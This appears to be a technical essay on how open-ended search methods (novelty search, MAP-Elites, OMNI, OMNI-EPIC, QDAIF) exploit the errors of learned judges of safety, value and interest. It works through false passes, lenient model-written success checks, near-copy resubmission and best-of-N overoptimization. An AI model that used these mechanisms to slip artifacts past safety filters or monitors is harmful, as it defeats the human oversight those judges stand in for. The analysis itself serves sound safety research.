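# How open-ended search exploits learned judges of safety, value and interest

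## Archives, open-ended search and learned judges

Open-ended search is a family of computer search methods meant to keep producing new and worthwhile things without a fixed final goal. An artifact is anything such a search produces and may keep, such as an image, a text, a training task, a program or a whole software agent. Open-ended search comes from artificial life, a field that studies lifelike processes in computers. Biological evolution produced human intelligence without a target, and researchers hoped software could keep inventing in the same way. Machine-learning researchers later used the idea for their own purposes, such as designing neural networks or giving agents an endless series of tasks.

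In most of these systems, a generator makes new artifacts, either by mutation (small random changes to an old one) or by prompting a language model. An archive stores the artifacts worth keeping, and the generator draws its parents, or the examples in its prompts, from the archive. Early systems used a formula to decide what the archive keeps, but many newer ones use a judge, a learned model that rates artifacts as safe, valuable or interesting on behalf of people who could not look at them all. A judge used as a pass-or-fail test for entry is called a filter.

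Every judge makes mistakes. The most important kind here is the false pass, in which the judge admits an artifact that the people it stands in for would reject on careful inspection. Judge exploitation occurs when a search raises its pass rate or score through the judge's errors. It doesn't require intent, since mutation and selection alone can produce it.

### An archive filling up

The simplest rule for an archive is to keep whatever differs enough from what it already holds. Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, built a whole method on that rule and called it novelty search. They tried it on simulated robots in a maze. Each robot gets 400 time steps to drive around, after which the search records where it stopped and ignores everything else about the trip. A robot's novelty is its average distance from its $k$ nearest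 neighbours among the stopping points in the archive and the current population:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th nearest neighbour of robot $x$. A robot whose novelty exceeds a threshold enters the archive permanently, and the most novel robots become parents.

Lehman and Stanley used $k = 15$, but a simpler example with five invented robots uses $k = 1$, a threshold of 3 and novelty measured only against the archive. The first robot never leaves the start at (0, 0) and enters because the archive is empty. The second rolls to (1, 0), a distance of 1, and stays out. The third drives north into a wall at (0, 8) and enters with a novelty of 8. The fourth hits the same wall at (1, 8) and stays out. The fifth gets along the wall to (6, 8) and enters because it is 6 away from the nearest point in the archive. Crashing into the first stretch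 of wall now earns a low novelty score. Once the search has exhausted the easy crashes, only robots that steer still score well, and eventually one of them reaches the goal, though the goal plays no part in the score.

In a maze full of dead ends that lead close to the goal, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs. The same algorithm succeeded in 3 of 40 when it scored robots by closeness to the goal, and in 4 of 40 when it selected them at random. Scoring by closeness did no better than random selection because it kept breeding robots that got stuck in the dead ends.

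Novelty search doesn't measure quality, though, so a robot that wobbles into a new corner counts for as much as one that drives straight there. Quality-diversity search looks for a set of artifacts that are both good and different from one another. Its standard example is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) set out in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. The algorithm divides the space of kinds into niches and keeps only the highest-scoring artifact found so far in each niche, called its elite. Mouret and Clune give the example of searching for the fastest robot at every combination of height and weight.

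In the maze example, suppose a grid divides the floor into squares, each square is a niche, and a robot is scored by how quickly it reaches its square. The search starts with some random robots. It then repeatedly picks an occupied square at random, mutates the elite there, and runs the offspring to see where it ends up. If that square is empty, the algorithm keeps the offspring. Otherwise, it keeps the faster robot and discards the slower one. An offspring that reaches a square at the north wall in 200 steps replaces an elite that needed 310. An offspring that takes 399 steps to reach an empty square is still kept, because there is no elite there to compare it with.

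This archive depends on measuring which niche an artifact belongs to and how good it is. In a maze, coordinates and a clock are enough to measure both. Stories, pictures and training tasks have no such instruments, so searches use learned judges instead.

### Why novelty alone fails

The maze is a favourable test for novelty search because a robot with two effectors on a walled floor can only end up in so many places. Lehman and Stanley's main reason for optimism was that the task itself limits the possible behaviours in this way. Mouret and Clune noted that the method works poorly when the space of behaviours is very large. In such a space, the search can always find another trivial variation.

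Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, imagine an agent that goes on rearranging silverware into slightly new configurations forever. Every arrangement is new, and the supply never runs out. (Lehman and Stanley are both among the authors, so this is partly a criticism of their own earlier method.)

An obvious fix is to favour tasks with high learning progress, meaning tasks on which the agent's success rate is currently changing. This rules out tasks that are impossible or already mastered, but not the silverware tasks, which the agent can learn. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the problem in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of the game Minecraft. They mixed 15 tasks that they considered interesting with 90 numerical repeats, such as collecting more pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks that the agent could never complete. An agent trained by learning progress alone typically learned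 9 of the 15 interesting tasks, because the repeats kept distracting it. When a language model also marked the boring tasks, so that training almost never included them, the agent learned 14.

### From formulas to foundation models

Researchers have tried many formulas for rewarding what makes a task interesting. The OMNI paper attributes their failure to Goodhart's law, in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *CHASE* (2026), a paper on what happens to online content when ranking is its only target, traces the law to Charles Goodhart in 1975 and gives a version closer to search: optimization pressure on a proxy weakens the proxy's tie to the underlying objective. For example, a search that rewards distance between behaviours may return many behaviours that are far apart by that measure but equally pointless.

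Zhang and colleagues propose replacing formulas for interest with a foundation model, a large model trained on enormous amounts of human text or images. People cannot define an interesting task, but they recognize one when they see it, and they write all the time about what interests and bores them. A model trained on that writing should already contain human notions of interest, so a researcher can describe what an agent can do and ask the model which tasks people would find interesting next.

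The experiments support part of this. Zhang and colleagues compared the language model with an oracle that had the correct labels, and agents learned almost equally well with either. The model also coped when the boring tasks were synonyms or combinations of the interesting ones. This is good evidence that the model can recognise repeats, but weaker evidence for the larger claim, because the researchers had fixed the list of tasks in advance. The Crafter experiment never evolved tasks to be rated interesting by the model, so it could not show how that pressure would affect the model's judgment.

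Goodhart's law also applies to measures that come from a neural network. Zhang and colleagues expect any model to show pathologies once a search optimizes against it. They give the example that if someone fine-tunes a task generator to produce tasks the model rates as interesting, the model may no longer be a good indicator of interest. They propose collecting more human ratings and updating the model as often as necessary. This is a form of refreshing, which means retraining, re-prompting or replacing the judge while the search runs.

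The proposal leaves open whether the model's verdict is itself a measure that fails once it becomes a target. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, a search tends to satisfy the signal instead of the true aim under two conditions: the signal must be learnable, and it must be easier to satisfy than the aim. A formula for novelty plainly meets both, but it is less clear whether a foundation model does. A foundation model responds to far more features of an artifact than a distance measure does, so the crudest tricks may not work on it. But nobody has a list of its errors, and a search needs only one that it can reach easily. The paper also recommends that deterministic checks override the judge, which is sensible for a software patch but not much use for judging interest, where no such check exists.

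The failure to watch for is overoptimization, in which the search selects so hard on a judge's score that true quality levels off or falls. That score keeps rising, so it cannot reveal the problem. Detecting it requires either a held-out judge, which scores artifacts but never influences the search, or spot checks, in which people inspect a sample of what the search's judge passed or rejected.

### What a false pass costs

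How much a judge's errors matter depends on what the judge stands for.

A safety judge decides, in place of people, whether an artifact could do harm. Even one false pass can be too many, so a good average record offers little assurance. Sometimes running the artifact is enough to cause the harm. For example, a robot controller can wreck the robot on its first trial, before anyone has scored it. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, use the term "selective discovery" for the problem of finding desirable points in a search space without ever evaluating a catastrophic one. They suggest a benchmark in which MAP-Elites must fill a list of wanted niches with high-scoring artifacts and never discover one for an unwanted niche.

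When a judge scores value, the people affected are the artifact's users, who want the poem to be good or the program to work. If the judge wrongly passes an artifact, MAP-Elites discards the better elite it replaces, and later offspring may descend from the worse one. People can usually repair this loss if they notice it in time, and for some artifacts, especially programs, an independent test can catch the error.

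Interest is the strangest of the three to judge. Zhang and colleagues define it as roughly "worthwhile to learn and sufficiently novel", so judging it is partly forecasting. The right answer also changes as the archive grows, because a task that was interesting last week may be a repeat today. Wrongly accepting one task wastes a little computing, but doing so repeatedly returns the search to the trivial tasks the judge was meant to filter out. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, worry about systems that spend their effort on harmless but obscure theorems or useless proteins. A judge that is too strict can also throw out stepping stones, the artifacts that look worthless but later lead somewhere, on which Lehman and Stanley based their case for novelty.

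### How much the designer controls

Ecoffet and colleagues wrote before language models were commonly used as judges, and their safety argument concerns open-ended search in general. They distinguish the *ideal objective* from the *explicit incentives*. The ideal objective is what the experimenter wants, including the unspoken wish that nobody gets hurt. The explicit incentives are the pressures that actually drive the search. In ordinary optimization the two are similar. Someone who wants an accurate classifier, for example, rewards accuracy. In open-ended search the explicit incentives are closer to a speculative hypothesis about which pressures will eventually produce something good. Evolution rewarded survival and reproduction, and intelligence emerged in the process. If the artifacts are themselves agents that learn, they acquire their own incentives, as humans acquired hunger, and these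 can differ from what the search rewarded.

The designer therefore has indirect control, which Ecoffet and colleagues compare to regulating an economy rather than designing a product. Their examples of such steering show mixed results. Breeders tamed foxes in only 30 generations, but the cane toads that Australians released to control a pest caused ecological havoc without solving the original problem. Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge that they offer few confident recommendations.

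One of its suggestions is to guide open-ended evolution with learned models of human preferences, because asking people at every step is impractical. A learned judge does seem to bring the search's reward closer to the designer's opinion. But the explicit incentive is then the judge's output, including its errors. The designer still influences the final products only through a long chain of archived ancestors, each admitted on the basis of that output.

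Hughes and colleagues are more hopeful, and their reason lies in how they define open-endedness. A system is open-ended for a given observer if its artifacts are both novel and learnable. Let $\ell(t, T)$ be the observer's error in predicting artifact $T$ after seeing the first $t$ artifacts. Novelty means that for any $t$ and any later $T$ there is a still later $T'$ that is harder to predict:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T)]$$

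Learnability means that a longer history helps, so that for $t < t' < T$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t', T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T)]$$

A television showing white noise fails the novelty test once the observer has learned that it is noise. A television that keeps switching to arbitrary new channels fails the learnability test, because past channels don't help the observer predict the next one. The choice of $\ell$ determines what counts as interesting, because it fixes the features that the observer cares to predict.

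If the observer is human, a search is no longer learnable, and therefore no longer open-ended, once people can't follow what it produces. Hughes and colleagues conclude that keeping humans able to understand and direct the system is part of making it useful at all, and that researchers should pursue safety and open-endedness together. They also suggest a "proxy observer" inside the system, with foundation models steering the search toward what people would find novel and interesting. This is a weakness in the argument, because open-endedness is defined relative to the human but the feedback comes from the proxy. A search could keep satisfying the proxy long after people had lost interest, and the feedback would not reflect the change.

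Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, adopt nearly the same definition and draw a gloomier conclusion from it. If a system must keep producing artifacts that today's observer cannot predict, then today's safety verdict will not cover them. They define the estimated risk of an artifact $A$ at time $t$ as

$$R_t(A) = \mathbb{E}[h(A) \mid M_t]$$

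where $h$ is the harm it does and $M_t$ is what the observer has learned so far. Certification fails when one artifact falls under the acceptable threshold and a later one exceeds it. A learned filter can fail in a worse way, which this condition leaves out. In the formula the estimate for the later artifact does exceed the threshold, so an observer who computes it gets a warning. With a false pass the estimate stays low and the harm is high.

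Sheth and colleagues also claim that speed, novelty and safety form a trilemma, in which improving any two necessarily degrades the third. Their example is OpenClaw, an autonomous agent that reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days of launch, while an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in its public registry of add-on skills. This example shows safety lagging behind fast growth, but it does not establish that the lag was unavoidable.

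The paper warns that learned models of what is interesting may be misaligned with human values, and so let through artifacts that are novel but uninformative or misleading. Yet it also suggests that language-model judges could approximate both novelty and risk where nobody can specify safety constraints formally, and it proposes overseers that evolve alongside the search, because people cannot inspect everything. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) is warier of systems that extend their own evaluation, arguing that the mechanism that would make them open-ended would also make them hard to constrain. An overseer that adapts is still a learned model, so a search that depends on its approval can exploit its errors too.

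## Where the judge sits in the search loop

How much a search gains from a judge's error depends on how the search uses the verdict. A mistaken approval can waste an hour of training in one system and permanently keep a bad artifact in the archive in another. A learned judge can act at five places in the loop: it can choose what to try next, admit or refuse a new artifact, rank competing artifacts within a niche, assign an artifact to its niche, or declare a task solved.

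### One cycle with a judge at every step

Suppose a MAP-Elites search generates tasks for a small wheeled robot, with separate niches for climbing tasks, carrying tasks and so on. A cycle begins when the search picks a parent task from the archive, such as driving up a ramp. The generator changes it so that the robot must balance a ball on the way up. The search then assesses whether the new task is worth keeping, assigns it to a niche, compares it with the elite there and trains a robot to see whether it can solve the task. If the ball task enters the archive, it may be a parent in the next cycle.

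A judge that chooses what to try next controls how the search uses its computing time. If it overrates the ramp task, the search produces many ramp tasks and neglects the rest. The judge can correct this error if it evaluates the task again. Underrating is harder to detect, because a parent that the judge underrates has few offspring, which leaves little evidence that it deserved more.

Each task is either admitted to the archive or refused. A task that barely passes is as likely to become a parent as an excellent one, so a false pass counts as much in the search as a real success. A task that the judge wrongly refuses is usually discarded, and people who inspect only the archive will never see it.

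When a judge ranks rivals, only the order matters. A judge that gives every climbing task ten points too many does no harm, because the elite and its challenger both get the bonus. An error can help the challenger win if it raises the challenger's score more than the elite's, for instance because the judge gives longer descriptions higher scores and the challenger's is longer. If the challenger wins that way, its inflated score then makes it harder to replace with better tasks that the judge scores correctly.

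A judge that assigns artifacts to niches also determines which artifacts compete with each other. Suppose the ball task belongs in the climbing niche, and the judge correctly scores it at 60 points. It would lose there to the current elite, which has 90. But if the judge mislabels it as a carrying task and the carrying niche is empty, the search keeps it and can generate new tasks from it.

Each task declared solved adds a skill that later tasks build on. If the test passes a robot that dropped the ball halfway up, the search will propose harder balancing tasks for a robot that can't balance. If the test wrongly fails the robot, the search moves away from tasks the robot could have managed.

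### Interest multiplied by learning progress

In OMNI the judge helps choose what to try next. In the Crafter experiment, Zhang and colleagues drew the agent's training tasks at random from a fixed list, with odds that depended on learning progress and on the judge.

To compute learning progress, they tested the agent at intervals and corrected its success rate on each task for luck, using the success rate of an agent that acts at random:

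$$p_{\text{norm}} = \frac{p_{\text{raw}} - p_{\text{random}}}{1 - p_{\text{random}}}$$

They then kept two running averages of the result, one that reacts quickly ($p_{\text{recent}}$) and one that lags behind it ($p_{\text{gradual}}$). The gap between the two shows how much the agent's ability has changed lately. The weight of task $t$ in the draw is

$$w(t) = \left| f(p_{\text{recent}}(t)) - f(p_{\text{gradual}}(t)) \right| \times m(t)$$

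Here $f$ magnifies changes at low success rates, and $m(t)$ is 1 for tasks the judge labels interesting and 0.001 for tasks it labels boring. The formula depends only on the size of the gap, not its direction, so a task that the agent is forgetting also gets more practice.

Some invented numbers show what the verdict does:

| Task | Learning progress | Verdict | Chance without the judge | Chance with the judge |
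|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | 0.02 | interesting | 3.8% | 9.1% |
| Place table | 0.20 | interesting | 38.5% | 90.8% |
| Collect 3 wood | 0.30 | boring | 57.7% | 0.1% |

Multiplying the two scores limits how much an error can raise a task's weight. An impossible task has no learning progress, so its weight stays at zero even if the judge rates it as interesting. An error does raise the weight when the judge rates a learnable task as interesting though it only repeats another. If the judge made that mistake about collecting three pieces of wood, the task would again take up more than half of the training.

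In the Crafter experiment, the judge is GPT-3, which is used only to pick out boring tasks. The algorithm first takes the task with the highest success rate, say "collect wood", and labels it interesting without consulting GPT-3. It then prompts GPT-3 to identify which of the remaining tasks are boring, given that the agent can already do this one. GPT-3 marks "collect 2 wood" and the tasks that require more wood. The algorithm next labels the most successful unlabeled task interesting, perhaps "place table", and prompts GPT-3 again with both tasks on the list. This continues until every task has a label. A task therefore counts as interesting if GPT-3 never marks it as boring, and any repeat that GPT-3 misses gets full weight.

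The algorithm redoes the labels after each round of tests, so it may correct a mistake. However, Zhang and colleagues stored the model's answers and reused them across runs to save money. An identical question got the same answer every time, so repeating the experiment ten times did not protect against an error in a stored answer.

A second version of OMNI doesn't use the fixed list. Zhang and colleagues placed an agent in AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen, and gave GPT-4 two lists: the tasks at which the agent succeeded more than 60 percent of the time, and those it had tried and could not yet do. GPT-4 proposed three new tasks at a time, and the system sampled from all the tasks collected so far, with probabilities based on learning progress. GPT-4 also wrote a check for each task, specifying a sequence of states that the kitchen must pass through.

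The model both chose the next task and wrote the rule for deciding whether it was solved. One task it proposed was to slice the potato with the knife. The check requires the potato to be visible, then the knife to be visible, then the potato to be sliced. It doesn't require the agent to hold the knife. If the simulator allows slicing without a knife in hand, an agent that sees the knife and then slices the potato passes.

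Agents trained this way learned 13 tasks, compared with 2 when the search added random tasks and used learning progress alone, and none when it sampled tasks uniformly. However, Zhang and colleagues counted passed checks, and GPT-4 had written the checks for OMNI's tasks.

### A task written as a program

Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, went further and had language models write each task as a complete program, with its own scenery and rewards. The archive keeps solved and failed tasks, each as a description and as code, and starts from three hand-written descriptions. One cycle runs as follows:

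1. The search picks a task at random from the archive and retrieves the tasks most similar to it, including failed ones. It measures similarity with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.
2. A language model reads these examples and describes a new task that should be interesting and within the robot's reach.
3. A language model turns the description into code for a physics simulator. If the code doesn't compile, the model gets the error messages and tries again, up to five times.
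4. A language model compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive. If it finds the task uninteresting, the search discards it.
5. A simulated robot trains on the task. It starts from the skills of a robot that solved the most similar task in the archive.
6. A piece of code checks whether the robot has succeeded. If so, the task enters the archive as solved. If not, the model revises the task and the robot tries again. After a fixed number of attempts, the task enters as failed.

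In one run, the robots had learned to cross a rainbow-coloured bridge with gaps and another bridge with moving segments. The model then proposed a bridge with both, and a robot that started from the moving-segment skill learned to cross it. Failures also shape the search. After a robot failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, later platform tasks left out the pushing, and the same would have happened if the robot had succeeded but the judge had wrongly marked the attempt as a failure.

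The check in step 4 exists because the model in step 2 receives only a small part of the archive and may reinvent something stored elsewhere in it. Faldor and colleagues compare this to a researcher getting an idea from a few papers and then searching the literature to see whether it is new. They also argue that evaluating a solution is often easier for a model than producing a good one.

In the run with the bridges, this check rejected only 1 of 23 tasks. The robots solved 16 of the other 22 and failed 6. The proposals may have been good, or the judge may have missed the same flaws as the generator. The experiments can't separate these explanations, because the control version without the check also dropped the instruction to propose interesting tasks.

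### Who decides that the robot succeeded

In Faldor and colleagues' system, a language model writes each task along with code that tests whether the robot has succeeded. They first considered showing snapshots of the robot to a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, but found such models too inaccurate in preliminary tests. For "run forward", the success test can check whether the robot has passed a certain point. The reward for the same task is more complicated because it has to teach the robot to run, which it does by rewarding speed and a natural gait.

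Within a single task, the success test is less open to exploitation than the reward because, as the paper argues, it doesn't affect how the robot learns. But the outer search uses the test to select which tasks enter the archive as solved and which robots pass on their skills. The cycle of revision and retraining also gives a lenient test several chances to pass a robot that hasn't done the task.

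One of the published programs shows how lenient a test can be. The robot's task is described as cleaning up a construction site by picking up bricks, metal scraps and planks, one at a time, and placing each in the correct bin. In the code, a piece counts as picked up once the robot touches it, and as placed once it then touches the correct bin. Each bin is also a solid block, so nothing could go inside. A robot that pushed every piece against the right block and drove back to its starting point would pass. No robot attempted the task, because the program comes from a 200-cycle demonstration in which the researchers skipped training and assumed that robots would solve every task.

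For the runs with real training, Faldor and colleagues asked 50 people to evaluate the robots, and their evaluations matched the success test 72.7 percent of the time. That rate doesn't separate false passes from false failures. The difference matters because a false pass adds a skill the robot lacks to the archive, while a false failure mostly makes the search miss an opportunity.

### Measuring progress with another verdict

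To tell whether a search is still getting anywhere, earlier researchers used ANNECS, short for Accumulated Number of Novel Environments Created and Solved. It counts the tasks that were neither too hard nor too easy for the agent and that the system eventually solved. A search that kept rearranging silverware could score well on it. Faldor and colleagues therefore added a condition: a foundation model must find the task interesting compared with the tasks already solved. They call the result ANNECS-OMNI. After $n$ tasks it equals

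$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i \, S_i \, I_i$$

where $L_i$ is 1 if task $i$ was of suitable difficulty, $S_i$ is 1 if the system solved it, $I_i$ is 1 if the model found it interesting, and each is otherwise 0.

The measure depends on learned judgment twice. $I_i$ is a model's verdict, and $S_i$ comes from a test that a model wrote. $I_i$ doesn't steer the search, so the model that supplies it is formally a held-out judge. But that model is given nearly the same question as the check that already decides which tasks go forward, and two models of the same kind may well make the same mistakes.

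OMNI-EPIC scored significantly higher on ANNECS-OMNI than versions without the archive or without the judge of interest, over five runs each. Its count was still rising when the runs ended, which Faldor and colleagues take as evidence that it keeps creating meaningfully new tasks. The rising count doesn't establish this, because a cumulative count can't fall, and each task the judge wrongly passes adds one if it meets the other conditions. A search that had learned to exploit the judge would therefore produce the same rising curve. The comparison with the version that has no judge is also biased toward OMNI-EPIC, which removes tasks that one model classifies as boring before another model counts the interesting ones.

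Faldor and colleagues also used a measure that doesn't involve the judge of interest. They converted each task into an embedding, projected the embeddings onto a two-dimensional grid and counted the occupied squares. OMNI-EPIC again did better than both controls, this time in runs without training. This is better evidence that the tasks differ from one another, though a distance between embeddings can't show that a task is worth learning.

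### Two questions about each story

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) builds language models into MAP-Elites. Its algorithm, QDAIF, searches for opinion pieces, stories and poems. Unlike OMNI and OMNI-EPIC, QDAIF makes these artifacts compete for niches, and its judge both assigns the niches and ranks the rivals.

In one experiment, every story had to involve a spy and a politician, and the archive had 20 niches that ran from horror to romance. The search began with three hand-written examples. In each of 2,000 cycles, it put stories from the archive into a prompt and a language model wrote another in the same vein. Another language model then answered a yes-or-no question about its quality or relevance. The search uses the log-probabilities of the two answers, which show how strongly the model favours one over the other. A standard way to turn them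 into a score between 0 and 1 is

$$q = \frac{e^{\ell_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{\ell_{\text{yes}}} + e^{\ell_{\text{no}}}}$$

where $\ell_{\text{yes}}$ and $\ell_{\text{no}}$ are the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no". Two stories can both get a clear yes and still compete, because a score of 0.98 beats 0.97. Any wording that makes the model slightly more confident is therefore worth something to the search, even if readers would see no improvement.

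A second question is about the story's genre, and the model's confidence in its answer determines where the story falls on a scale from horror to romance. The story then fills the niche at that position if it is empty, or competes with the elite already in it, as in any MAP-Elites search.

Bradley and colleagues found that equal steps in the model's confidence didn't match the changes that readers notice, so they made the niches narrower toward the ends of the scale. At one end, seven niches fit into a twentieth of the scale, the width of a single niche if all 20 were equal. Those seven are on average less than a hundredth of the scale wide, so a trivial rewording could move a story from a niche with a strong elite to one with a weak elite or none.

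Some of the texts that survived single runs on other scales also show what can go wrong. On a scale from poetic to formal, one niche toward the poetic end held a rambling text built from phrases such as "a walk of memories, a walk of grace". The judge had given it a score of 0.12, so anyone who checked the score could at least spot the problem, but after 1,900 cycles nothing better had reached that niche.

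There was no such warning in a niche near the historical end of another scale, which ran from historical fiction to science fiction. The niche held a story about a politician and a spy in "a land of political intrigue", with no clear historical setting. The judge had scored it 0.99, and a properly historical story would need a higher score to replace it, so one wrong label and one very high score can close a niche almost permanently. The model agreed with human readers about a text's category only 73 percent of the time, so wrong labels aren't rare.

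GPT-4 rated each poem from 1 to 10 and picked its closest genre from haiku, sonnet, ballad, limerick and hymn. The question has no "none of these" option, so a free-verse poem must be given one of the five labels. Repeated ratings of the same poem differed by at most one point. Bradley and colleagues regard this as high consistency, but one lucky point is enough for a new poem to replace an elite of equal quality, and the new poem then keeps the higher rating.

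QDAIF's usual measure of success, the QD score, has the same weakness as ANNECS-OMNI. It adds up the quality of the best text in every niche. The judge both rates quality and assigns niches, so a text put in the wrong niche raises the score whenever that niche was empty.

### Judging before or after the run

A filter that acts before the run has only a description or source code to judge, while one that acts afterwards can use what the artifact did. In OMNI-EPIC, the check for interest comes before training and avoids spending compute on dull tasks, but it can't detect that a moving bridge throws off every robot. The success test can use that outcome, but only after the compute has been spent on training. Stories are an easier case because QDAIF's judge can read one in full before it affects anyone.

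OMNI-EPIC's filters check for interest and success, but not danger. The loop also tries to compile new code before it checks for interest. This order does little harm while the code only moves blocks around a simulator. But Faldor and colleagues hope that later versions will download, install and modify software, and such code could do damage as soon as it ran. A safety filter would have to come before the code first runs.

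Ecoffet and colleagues pose the problem of selective discovery, in which the search must never evaluate a catastrophic artifact, so the judge has to screen artifacts before evaluation. MAP-Elites normally determines an artifact's niche only after evaluating it. In the benchmark that Ecoffet and colleagues propose, the designer steers the search away from unwanted niches by choosing which elites to favour as parents.

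They hope that the search can use relationships in meaning between niches. If throwing is forbidden, it might avoid breeding from robots that already swing their loads. They also suggest a simpler test, in which novelty search must find as many new behaviours as possible without evaluating any that crash into a wall. This would handicap novelty search in a maze, where it gets past the walls by first trying the easy crashes until they are no longer new.

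Ecoffet and colleagues also ask what it would cost to guarantee a given level of confidence, and a simple calculation gives some idea. Suppose a fraction $c$ of the candidates are catastrophic and a filter misses a fraction $m$ of those. If the errors are independent, the chance that the search evaluates no catastrophe in $n$ candidates is

$$(1 - cm)^n$$

If 1 percent of candidates are catastrophic ($c = 0.01$) and the filter misses 1 percent of those ($m = 0.01$), the chance that no catastrophe gets through in 10,000 candidates is only 37 percent. Raising that chance to 95 percent would require a filter that misses no more than about one catastrophe in 1,950. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the miss rate stays the same while the search selects for whatever passes.

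A simulator removes part of the difficulty, because a filter can judge a robot controller by the result of a simulated run before the controller runs on a real robot. If the controller crashes in simulation, the search can keep it off the real robot. This works only to the extent that the simulator resembles the world. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest studying the gap between simulation and reality with two simulators, a crude one for the search and a more accurate one in place of reality.

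The MAP-Elites benchmark needs a reliable way to assign each artifact to a niche. If a learned judge assigns the niches, it may place a controller that wrecks the robot in one of the wanted niches, and the benchmark will credit the search for finding it.

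## Why a search that keeps running finds the judge's errors

A judge's error rate depends on the artifacts it is given. Someone who tests it on a few hundred ordinary artifacts may find that it wrongly passes 5 percent of the bad ones, but that figure applies only to those artifacts. A search that runs for thousands of cycles produces stranger ones, submits near-copies of what the judge has already rejected, and breeds new artifacts from whatever the judge passes. Some small calculations, all with invented numbers, show how much difference this can make.

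### When good proposals become rare

Suppose that 10 percent of a generator's proposals are good, and that the judge passes 90 percent of the good ones and 5 percent of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 proposals it admits 90 good ones and 45 bad ones, so 67 percent of the admitted artifacts are good. In general, let $g$ be the share of good proposals, $h$ the judge's pass rate for good ones and $f$ its pass rate for bad ones. The good share of admissions is then

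$$\frac{gh}{gh + (1-g)f}$$

With $h$ fixed at 90 percent, the result depends heavily on the other two:

| Good proposals ($g$) | Bad ones passed ($f$) | Good share of admissions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 67% |
| 1% | 5% | 15% |
| 1% | 20% | 4% |

The judge is equally accurate in the first two rows, but good proposals are rarer in the second, so the few bad proposals it passes outnumber the good ones. In the last row the judge also makes more mistakes, and 96 percent of the proposals that enter the archive are false passes.

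A rule that rewards novelty pushes the search toward the last row. The archive tends to fill with ordinary artifacts first because they are the easiest to make. Once those no longer count as new, the search has to look among unusual artifacts. Far more unusual tasks are pointless than worth learning, so $g$ falls. Meanwhile, $f$ tends to rise because the judge's training data contained few unusual artifacts, so the judge has to extrapolate.

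*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example of bad extrapolation by a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict what people will prefer. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, the model may learn that longer is always better and keep rewarding length well past the point where readers benefit.

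The generator can have the opposite effect. If good examples from the archive help a language model write better proposals, $g$ may rise for a while, and the archive may improve even though the judge does not.

### Trying again with near-copies

Suppose a judge passes a certain bad artifact 5 percent of the time, and makes a fresh random error on each near-copy of it. The chance that at least one of $n$ near-copies gets through is

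$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^n$$

The chance that at least one copy passes is 64 percent for 20 copies and more than 99 percent for 100. The archive then holds a copy that passed, usually with no record of the ones that failed. Storing the judge's answers prevents an identical artifact from being judged again, but changing one word is enough to get a new answer.

Some judges are more consistent than this and pass either all the near-copies of an artifact or none, so resubmitting copies to them gains nothing. But if such a judge always passes 5 percent of the kinds of bad artifact, a search that tries 20 unrelated kinds has the same 64 percent chance of finding one that the judge passes, and novelty searches routinely try unrelated kinds.

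Generating many near-copies also inflates scores when an archive keeps the best-rated one. If the ratings of equally good near-copies have a standard deviation of one point, the highest of 20 ratings is on average 1.9 points too high.

### Keeping the highest score

A filter treats all passes alike, but a search that ranks artifacts favours those with the largest errors in their favour. To see how strongly, let each artifact's score $S$ be its true value $V$ plus an error. Suppose that values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that errors are independent of them and follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $s^2$. The expected value of an artifact with score $x$ is

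$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S = x] = \frac{x}{1 + s^2}$$

and the rest of the score is error.

Best-of-N selection draws $N$ artifacts and keeps the one with the highest score. For $N = 1{,}000$ the winner lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and one standard deviation of the scores is $\sqrt{1+s^2}$. These are the averages for a fairly accurate judge ($s = 1$) and a poor one ($s = 3$):

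| Error ($s$) | Candidates ($N$) | Winner's score | Winner's true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 10 | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 10.3 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 12.2 | 1.2 |

With 1,000 candidates, the poor judge produces a winner with more than twice the score and less than half the value. Going from 10 to 10,000 candidates adds 7.3 points to the poor judge's winning score but only 0.7 to the true value.

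In the table, value grows slowly but never falls. Gao and colleagues derive the same formula. They conclude that true quality would always rise with the score if independent normal noise were the only problem, but in their experiments quality rose and then fell.

### Curves that rise and then fall

Measuring overoptimization takes more ratings of true quality than Gao and colleagues could afford to collect from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, in place of human raters. They then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which answer in each of 90,000 pairs the gold model scored higher. A language model wrote up to 60,000 answers to a prompt, and the gold model scored the answer that a proxy had scored highest.

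As the number of answers $n$ grew, the gold score of the winner followed a simple curve:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

Here $d$ measures how far selection has moved the chosen answers from what the language model usually writes. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The constant $\alpha$ is the gain per unit of $d$ at the start, and $\beta$ determines how quickly that gain shrinks as $d$ grows. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then falls, while the proxy's score keeps rising.

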